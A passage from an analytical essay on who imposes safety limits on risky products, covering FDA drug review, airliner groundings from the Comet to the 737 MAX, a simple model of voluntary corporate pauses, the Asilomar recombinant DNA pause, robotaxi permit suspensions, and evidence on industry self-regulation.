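Critics replied that new drug introductions had been falling since about 1959, three years before the law, and that some of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones. Sales are also a poor test of whether a medicine works. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,000 of them ineffective.

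Comparing the United States with other countries is a better way to judge the amendments than comparing it with a forecast. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something besides the amendments was therefore making drugs harder to discover, but the amendments probably made the American decline considerably worse. Britain had also begun reviewing new drugs after thalidomide, though less strictly, so the comparison may understate how much regulation contributed. Peltzman was probably right that the amendments delayed or prevented some useful drugs, but he blamed them for too much of the decline.

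Complaints about slow reviews eventually led Congress to give the FDA deadlines again. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency aims to decide on most applications by a deadline. A drug is no longer approved automatically if the FDA misses the deadline, as it was in Kelsey's day, but companies and Congress do complain.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up just before the review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal by the company as drugs approved at any other time. They also had 4.4 times the odds of a later boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

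FDA staff disputed the study's data. Safety withdrawals are also rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. The possibility that reviewers take longer over riskier drugs is not a very convincing explanation for the result, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which should have been the hardest cases. The study is reasonable evidence that a regulator with full power to refuse can still make worse decisions when it has to hurry.

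### The five questions

| | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Thalidomide in the US | Vioxx | Elevidys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the danger? | Doctors in Tulsa and the AMA | Doctors in Germany and Australia, after Kelsey had questioned the evidence | Merck's own trials | Doctors and Sarepta, which reported deaths to the FDA |
| Who acted first? | The AMA warned the public, and Massengill asked for returns | The FDA, by withholding approval | Merck | Sarepta for patients who cannot walk, the FDA for the rest |
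| Under what authority? | Seizure for misbranding | The power to refuse approval, which did not cover research tablets | The company's own choice | The company's own choice, then an informal request |
| How long did the limit last? | Permanently | Until 1998, when the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy | Permanently | Under a week for patients who can walk, still in force for others |
| Who wrote the standing rule? | Congress, in 1938 | Congress, in 1962 | Congress, in 2007 | The FDA, using its 2007 powers |

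## Who set the limits after air crashes?

An airliner, like a medicine, needs government approval before it can go on sale. Regulators can also ground a model within hours of a crash, forbidding airlines to fly it. With the Comet, the DC-10 and the 737 MAX, they at first took weaker measures, and each time a second accident followed, apparently from the same fault. Regulators also rely heavily on delegation, letting a company's own staff carry out official safety checks.

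### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers for the state-owned British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC immediately suspended Comet passenger flights, according to the report of the official inquiry, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955). The minister could have withdrawn the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, but he left it in force.

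A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then looked for the cause. The minister had made the Board responsible for writing technical requirements and examining aircraft. Airlines, manufacturers and insurers held twelve of the Board's eighteen seats. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. It also considered metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated stress, but mainly in the wings. De Havilland had pressurised a test cabin about 18,000 times, and its designers believed this had removed any doubt about the cabin.

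BOAC modified its Comets "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested," in the words of the Board's chairman, Lord Brabazon. The minister also consulted a separate Air Safety Board, which acknowledged that nobody had found the cause but saw "no justification for imposing special restrictions." Brabazon sat on that board too, so its advice was not fully independent. Flights resumed on 23 March, ten weeks after BOAC had stopped them. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. BOAC immediately suspended flights again, and by 12 April the minister had withdrawn the Comet's certificate.

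Government engineers found the fault by putting a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and pumping water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains why the company's own test had been misleading. De Havilland had first pressurised its test cabin to twice the working pressure, well beyond what the rules required, and this had strengthened the metal around the windows. The cabin then survived 16,000 further cycles, whereas the aircraft lost near Elba had made only 1,290 flights. From 1956, British rules required fatigue tests on a cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

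BOAC acted faster than the government both times, and de Havilland had tested its aircraft more thoroughly than the law required. But the airline and the manufacturer did most of the work of deciding when the Comet was safe again, and the officials who approved its return had no better explanation for the crash than the companies had. After the second grounding, the Comet did not carry airline passengers for four years.

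### The DC-10

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door came off an American Airlines DC-10 at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure collapsed part of the cabin floor and damaged the flight controls, but the crew landed safely in Detroit. The door could look closed when its latches had not engaged properly, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA Near Windsor*. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot make rules. It recommended a lock that nobody could close unless the pins were fully in place, and a floor that could withstand a sudden loss of pressure in the hold.

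Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, could make those changes compulsory. One of its regional offices began preparing an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct a fault. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) says the FAA's administrator then took the unusual step of intervening personally. He and the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division agreed that a far-reaching order was unnecessary. Instead, the company would send airlines service bulletins, which recommend changes but don't legally require them. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* says people usually call this a "gentlemen's agreement."

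Fifteen days after the accident, Dan Applegate, an engineering director at the subcontractor that built the fuselage, warned his superiors in a memo that more doors would come open and aircraft would probably be lost. His company did not pass the warning to the FAA. On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The factory had recorded the plane's door lock as modified, but workers had not finished the job. A binding order might also have failed to expose the false record, but it would have given the FAA a reason to check. After the crash the FAA made changes to the door compulsory and later ordered stronger or better-vented floors in wide-body jets.

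The FAA was much stricter in 1979. On 25 May an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 leaving Chicago, and 273 people died. The FAA first ordered inspections, then suspended the DC-10's certificate on 6 June, after mechanics had found more damage and a federal judge had ordered it to ground the aircraft. No American airline could fly the model again until 13 July. Investigators traced the accident mainly to a shortcut in airline maintenance that had cracked the engine's mounting, whereas the FAA had earlier left a known design flaw to a private understanding. The number of deaths probably explains the stricter response better than the seriousness of the defect does.

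### How Boeing helped to certify the 737 MAX

The FAA gives three main approvals: a type certificate for a design, a production certificate for a factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirming that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets some Boeing employees do official work on its behalf, although Boeing still pays them. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, explains that these employees act with the FAA's authority and work in a separate unit within the company.

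For a new design, the process works roughly like this:

1. Boeing lists the safety rules that apply and proposes how it will show that the design meets each one.
2. The FAA chooses which items to check itself and which to leave to the ODA unit.
3. Boeing's engineers run the tests and write the safety analyses.
4. Members of the ODA unit review the delegated items and sign them for the FAA.
5. FAA officials review the rest and sign the type certificate.

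FAA officials signed the certificate for the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. They had delegated most of the work, including the safety assessment of new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. The software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

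Boeing originally designed its MCAS software to move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 of a degree. After test flights in 2016, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speeds. Some FAA test staff knew about the change, but the safety assessment Boeing gave the agency still described the weaker version. Boeing's chief technical pilot also persuaded FAA training officials, who did not know about the change, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

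Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MCAS software seem minor. It was selling the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took about ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic.

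The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote that report, blamed Boeing's mistakes and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA," which they attributed to regulatory capture. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which would mean that the rules were also at fault.

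There are serious arguments for delegation. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft far better than any inspector. And under this system, only one passenger had died in an accident on a large American airline in the ten years before the Ethiopian crash.

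Elwell's figures are a good reason to keep delegation, but they don't explain why the FAA delegated the assessment of software that could force an aircraft into a dive. The weak step in the process was the second, in which the FAA relied on Boeing's description to decide which systems to assess itself. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Hiring ten thousand more employees would not have solved that problem if Boeing had given them the same documents.

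### Five months between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The same problem had occurred on the same aircraft the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning of it.

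The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, directing pilots to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but did not mention MCAS in it. In December FAA specialists estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the public learned of the estimate only at a House hearing a year later.

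The estimated fifteen crashes were spread over several decades, so the risk in any one month seemed fairly low. The FAA also expected the new software within months, which makes its decision easier to understand. But the estimate depended on a guess about how pilots would behave, and one of the few crews known to have faced the problem had just failed to control it. The FAA could have grounded the fleet until the fix was ready. Passengers couldn't weigh the risk themselves because nobody had told them about it.

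On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another false sensor reading had triggered MCAS. The pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, as the FAA's directive advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

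### Who grounded the 737 MAX first?

China, whose airlines flew more MAXs than any other country's, grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the day after the crash. Ethiopian Airlines and Indonesia also stopped flying it that day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening Elwell said that the FAA's review had found no basis for a grounding. Boeing's chief executive had called President Trump the same day to argue that the aircraft was safe. Canada grounded it on the morning of 13 March, and Trump announced the American grounding that afternoon.

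The FAA said it had waited for data. New satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site linked the Ethiopian flight to the Lion Air one. China had acted two days earlier on weaker evidence. The FAA was one of the last regulators to act, even though it had already predicted more crashes in an internal estimate that other countries' regulators did not have. That estimate gave it a reason to act beyond the fact that others had grounded the aircraft, which generally should not be enough on its own.

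The American grounding lasted 20 months, until November 2020. Europe conducted its own review and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Because countries control their own airspace, they could set stricter limits than the manufacturer's home regulator.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but tightened it. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path on its own. The FAA has a say in who joins an ODA unit, and managers may not interfere with its members' official work. Before delegating work on a new safety-critical feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond to it.

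The next two versions of the MAX took much longer to approve. The FAA (2026) certified the smaller MAX 7 in August after almost a decade of review, and said that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas. It approved the larger MAX 10 in October. Boeing once expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023 but now expects to deliver it in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). More than 1,500 orders were awaiting the MAX 10's approval.

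Congress also softened one of its own requirements. The 2020 law gave manufacturers two years before new designs had to have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. In December 2022, Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still uncertified, from the deadline in return for other safety improvements. Boeing had argued, reasonably, that pilots were safer when every version of the MAX had a similar cockpit, but it had also suggested that it might cancel the MAX 10 without the exemption.

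### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 over Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, a door plug that fills an unused emergency exit, had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Alaska Airlines grounded its own MAX 9s that night. The next day the FAA grounded 171 of the aircraft, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). The agency approved a detailed inspection procedure on 24 January, and flights resumed within days.

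In the same announcement, the FAA (2024) also refused to let Boeing expand MAX production or open new production lines until it had fixed its quality problems. In practice, this limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call the cap unprecedented. The FAA had leverage because Boeing needs FAA approval for both its factories and its finished aircraft.

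Limiting the production rate made sense because hurried work was a likely source of the defects. A six-week audit found failures in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing processes and handled parts. The FAA gave the company 90 days to write a plan for correcting them, and senior officials began reviewing its progress with Boeing every week. The agency later sought $3.1 million in fines for violations around that time, but for a company of Boeing's size, a limit on how many aircraft it could sell was a far stronger incentive.

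For much of the time, though, Boeing built fewer planes than the cap allowed. Yamat and Funk (2025) report in *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* that production fell well below 38 a month in 2024, partly because a strike idled factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the cap only in the second quarter of 2025. The FAA raised it to 42 that October and approved 47 in May 2026, each time after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. By September Boeing was struggling to reach 47 because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The cap therefore directly limited output for perhaps a few months, although it also stopped managers from planning a rapid increase before they had fixed the factory.

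Boeing has also had a say in how fast production rises. It and the FAA set the performance goals it must meet before each increase, and the company proposes when to make the increase. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, wants to raise monthly production by about five aircraft roughly every six months and eventually reach 63 a month, according to AviationPros. Boeing is aiming for 52 a month in 2027. To go much faster, it will need a new production line in Everett, Washington. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* on 23 November that the FAA had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate but had not finished the audit that would let Boeing deliver aircraft from the line.

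### Giving the work back to Boeing

After the MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. It was considering returning this work to Boeing in 2023, but the door-plug failure stopped the plan, according to Aviación al Día (2025). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing certificates for some aircraft. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue them again for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

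The comparison is some evidence that Boeing's inspectors can do the job, but weaker evidence that they will keep doing it well under pressure, because they knew during the trial that the FAA was comparing their findings with its own.

Taking away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates was also poorly suited to both failures. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft was built to its approved design, and in 2018 the approved design was itself dangerous. In 2023, the FAA's own inspectors were issuing the certificates for every new MAX, including the one that left the factory without its bolts, a defect hidden behind a cabin wall. The FAA now plans to have its inspectors spend more time on the earlier stages of production, where they are more likely to see such a mistake. It never withdrew the rest of Boeing's delegated authority, which it renewed in May 2025 for three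 years.

### The five questions

| | Comet | DC-10 cargo door | 737 MAX crashes | Door plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the danger? | The crashes revealed it, and government engineers found the cause | The NTSB, after a near miss | The Lion Air crash revealed it, and the FAA estimated the risk | The failure in flight revealed it |
| Who acted first? | BOAC | The FAA and McDonnell Douglas, by agreement | The FAA, with advice to pilots. China was the first to ground the aircraft | Alaska Airlines, then the FAA |
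| Under what authority? | The airline's own choice, then a binding order | An informal agreement | Binding orders | The airline's own choice, then binding orders |
| How long did the limit last? | Ten weeks, then four years | No binding limit until after the 1974 crash | 20 months in the United States, almost four years in China | About three weeks for the grounding. The production cap is looser but still in force |
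| Who wrote the standing rule? | British aviation authorities, in 1956 | The FAA, after the 1974 crash | Congress, in 2020 | Nobody. Boeing wrote a plan that the FAA supervises |

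## When does voluntary restraint hold without a binding rule?

BOAC stopped flying the Comet before any official told it to, and Merck withdrew Vioxx without an order from the FDA. Other companies have kept going until a regulator stopped them, partly because a company that pauses pays for the delay itself while much of the benefit goes to other people. A simple model shows when a company might pause anyway.

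### A model of the choice to pause

Suppose a company is deciding whether to pause a risky product. *H* is the harm that a pause would avoid, in dollars, and *s* is the share of that harm the company would bear itself through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged name. Pausing delays the company's income, at a cost of *c*, and lets its rivals get ahead, at a further cost of *g*. A company that considers only its own finances will pause if

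*s* × *H* > *c* + *g*

In an invented example, *H* is $1 billion, *c* is $100 million and *g* is $200 million. Pausing alone costs the company $300 million, so it pauses only if *s* is above 0.30. If every company has to pause, none loses ground to a rival, so *g* is zero and an *s* above 0.10 is enough.

A company with an *s* of 0.20 falls between these thresholds. It would lose $100 million by pausing alone but gain $100 million from a rule that stopped everyone, so its executives can sincerely ask for regulation while continuing to sell. A company with an *s* of 0.05 would oppose even a general rule. The public would still want one, because it would avoid $1 billion of harm at a cost of $100 million per company. Money that a company loses to its rivals isn't a cost to the public as a whole, because the rivals gain it.

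The threat of regulation adds a cost to carrying on. If *R* is what a strict new law would cost the company, and *p* is how much likelier that law becomes if the company doesn't pause, the condition becomes

*s* × *H* + *p* × *R* > *c* + *g*

If failing to pause raises the chance of a law costing $500 million by 25 percentage points, it adds $125 million to a company's expected costs, which is enough to make the company with an *s* of 0.20 pause alone. But the threat works only if it depends on what that company does. In an industry with hundreds of firms, one firm's pause hardly changes the chance of a new law, so each firm can leave the pausing to others. A regulator that can suspend one company's permit avoids this problem.

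The model may overestimate the benefit of pausing alone. If rivals would cause half the harm anyway, the pause avoids only $500 million and the threshold for *s* doubles to 0.60. Managers also must guess *H*, and those who believe their product is safe will see no reason to pause. They can control the costs more easily, because a short pause keeps both *c* and *g* low, as Anthropic's six-week training delay probably did.

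### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Nobody had fallen ill, so the scare was about a new capability.

In April 1974 a small group of scientists led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, agreed to ask researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments. Their letter, published that summer in Science and Nature, covered work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The letter had no legal force, but no breach of the pause seems to have come to light.

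The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes what followed. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met for four days at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the pause. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, met to begin turning the scientists' recommendations into rules.

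In the model's terms, scientists gave up little by pausing. The pause ruled out only certain experiments, so a laboratory could continue most of its work, and the full pause lasted only about seven months. Stanford even applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another, so a scientist who stopped could be fairly confident that competitors had stopped too. The scientists also had a strong reason to fear outside control if something went wrong.

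The NIH issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in June 1976. Researchers with federal funding could lose their grants for breaking them, but private companies were free to ignore them. This mattered more each year as the industry grew. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, was also founded in 1976. Drug companies generally said they followed the guidelines, but the NIH had no power to check.

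Competition also tempted people whom the guidelines did cover. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the rat gene for insulin. The team used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The public learned of the breach only months later. Nobody was hurt, but the breach came once there was a prize for finishing first, which had raised *g*.

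### Cambridge, and why Congress did not legislate

Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed the first American law on recombinant DNA to bind everyone. Harvard planned to renovate a laboratory for genetic research that needed extra containment, and some of its own biologists objected. At a public hearing in June 1976, Mayor Al Vellucci warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein," according to Cambridge Day. The council debated a total ban, which would have covered MIT as well as Harvard. The NIH published its guidelines on the day of the hearing, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

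The following month the council imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it by another three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. A panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, studied the risks during those months. In February 1977 the council accepted their advice to let the research proceed. It passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including any that a company might open.

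Other local governments followed, and a federal law began to look inevitable. Two bills were before Congress by March 1977, and members introduced fourteen more over the next few years, but none became law. Many scientists had at first wanted a federal statute to override the local ones, but they lobbied hard against the stricter bills. They also had new evidence from specialists in infectious disease, who concluded in 1977 that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria used in most of the work was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored one of the toughest bills, withdrew his support for it that autumn.

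The NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years as laboratories gained experience and, according to Xconomy, the feared dangers did not appear. Congress therefore did not have to decide how to handle a failing voluntary system. Asilomar shows that researchers can keep a short, narrow pause by agreement, but it is weaker evidence about a long one, because from 1976 researchers had federal grants to lose. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, but for much of that time they had reason to think that a careless accident would bring a law.

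### Uber after the death in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She is thought to be the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. A safety driver was behind the wheel but did not brake in time. According to Miner (2018), in *Uber Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, Uber stopped its tests in every city within hours.

Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's right to test autonomous cars on the state's roads. He had welcomed the cars in 2016, after California stopped them because Uber would not apply for a permit. In a letter quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars*, he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first and wrote that a police video of the moments before it had disturbed him.

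Uber had already parked all its self-driving cars, but the order took away its choice about when to resume testing in Arizona. About half of the company's 200 self-driving cars were there, and Uber was already behind Waymo, its main rival (Schwartz, 2018, *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*). In May, Uber closed its Arizona programme and dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*). It resumed testing on public roads that December, in Pittsburgh.

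Uber's quick decision to pause fits the model, even though the company was trailing and had a lot to lose from a pause. Uber would have borne nearly all the consequences of a second death, which might well have ended the programme. Its cars were also tests and brought in almost no revenue. Among companies whose cars had not killed anyone, Toyota suspended its tests for a time, but Waymo carried on.

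### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Cruise kept its cars running for another three weeks. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. The DMV's grounds included that the cars were not safe for public use (CBS News, *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*) and that Cruise had not disclosed full details of the collision (KQED, *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless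 Taxis in San Francisco*). Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country, where California had no authority.

Cruise had more reason than Uber to keep operating. It was competing with Waymo for passengers on the same streets, and both had won permission to charge for rides around the clock only weeks earlier. Cruise could also blame the human driver for the first impact. Its own car contributed to the injury by dragging the victim, but people who knew only about the first impact had little reason to demand a pause. Keeping quiet about the dragging reduced the share of the harm that Cruise expected to bear.

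The tactic failed because the DMV found out and could suspend the permits at once. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December, by which time the concealment had cost the company far more than it could have earned from three weeks of fares.

### Waymo's freeway pauses in 2026

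Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, restricted its own cars much more readily. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency, its driverless cars went past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. An internal safety committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had changed how its cars responded to closures.

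On 18 May, seven more Waymo cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The committee imposed new restrictions the next day, and Waymo told FOX Business that it expected to resume freeway rides "soon" (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive themselves on freeways. Because it owns every car, the recall meant updating their software. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

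The new software did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety." The public learned of the order six days later, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

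Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the day of California's order, according to a spokesperson cited in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company could sustain a wider suspension than California required because it was still providing more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. A death on a Texas freeway would also have hurt its chances of returning to California's freeways.

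Waymo says its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. Nobody was hurt in the November incidents on Route 101. If Waymo's figures are right, a ban could put some passengers into more dangerous cars. But Bryan Reimer of MIT, quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), points out that Waymo keeps changing its software, so its past record may not show how safe the current cars are. An average over all roads is also weak evidence of how the cars behave around people repairing a freeway. The DMV's order was reasonable because it applied only where the cars had repeatedly failed.

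Deciding when to end a pause was harder for Waymo than starting one. It restricted its cars within a day or so of noticing a pattern, but it twice wrongly concluded that they were ready. The DMV mentioned the earlier failure when it explained its order to KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The restriction now stays until Waymo satisfies the department that it has fixed the fault. A company earns some credit for stopping publicly, but it decides when to restart based on internal tests that outsiders rarely see, after weeks of losing money.

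### Responsible Care

Robotaxi companies are few and their cars are easy to film, but most industries are harder to monitor. The best evidence on whether companies in those industries keep their promises comes from the chemical industry.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the proportion with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It included more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company should cut its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association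 had not expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the Responsible Care code worked. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than similar firms outside the programme.

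Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons, which adjusted for differences such as size and visibility, they improved more slowly. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within the same firm or plant, but that test was weak because few firms joined or left during the period. We can therefore be fairly confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, but less confident that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

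The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and customers' attention to the firms outside it. If so, membership gave a company some protection from criticism whether or not the company changed anything.

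Bhopal had given these companies a strong shared reason to improve, but that was not enough. King and Lenox contrast them with the nuclear utilities, whose inspection body, INPO, could rely on a federal regulator that could close a plant. They propose that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders." The association was already moving towards outside checks when they wrote. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report and claimed some credit for improving the programme.

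### When do companies keep a promise to police themselves?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied promises made by individual plants instead of an industry code. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and fix them. Many plants that use this scheme also commit to regular self-policing. Short and Toffel used records of industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which plants kept that commitment.

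Plants were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it. More surprisingly, plants also kept the promise more often when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because a manager who promises something to escape a penalty already has what he wanted.

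This complicates the idea that a threat of law makes companies behave. In the model, the threat works only if the company expects to be penalized for its later conduct. If officials drop the threat as soon as a company makes a promise, *p* falls to zero and the company's incentives return to what they were before the threat. Frequent inspection maintains the pressure after the promise. It also applies to rivals, so a company that spends money on compliance is less likely to fall behind one that doesn't.

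Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants which committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but only if they had clean records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of plants that had made the commitment. That is a sensible use of inspectors' time at plants with good records, but at plants with bad ones, scrutiny is what is most likely to make the promise work. The promise itself also may not have caused the improvement, because plants chose whether to commit and some of the good ones might have improved anyway.

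### Which conditions does the evidence support?

Outside inspection has the best support as a condition for voluntary restraint to hold. It separates the plants that kept their promises from many of those that didn't, and its absence is the most obvious weakness of Responsible Care. The robotaxi cases also support this, because Cruise's restraint depended on what officials knew about the crash. But inspection is of limited use if the inspector can report only to the company.

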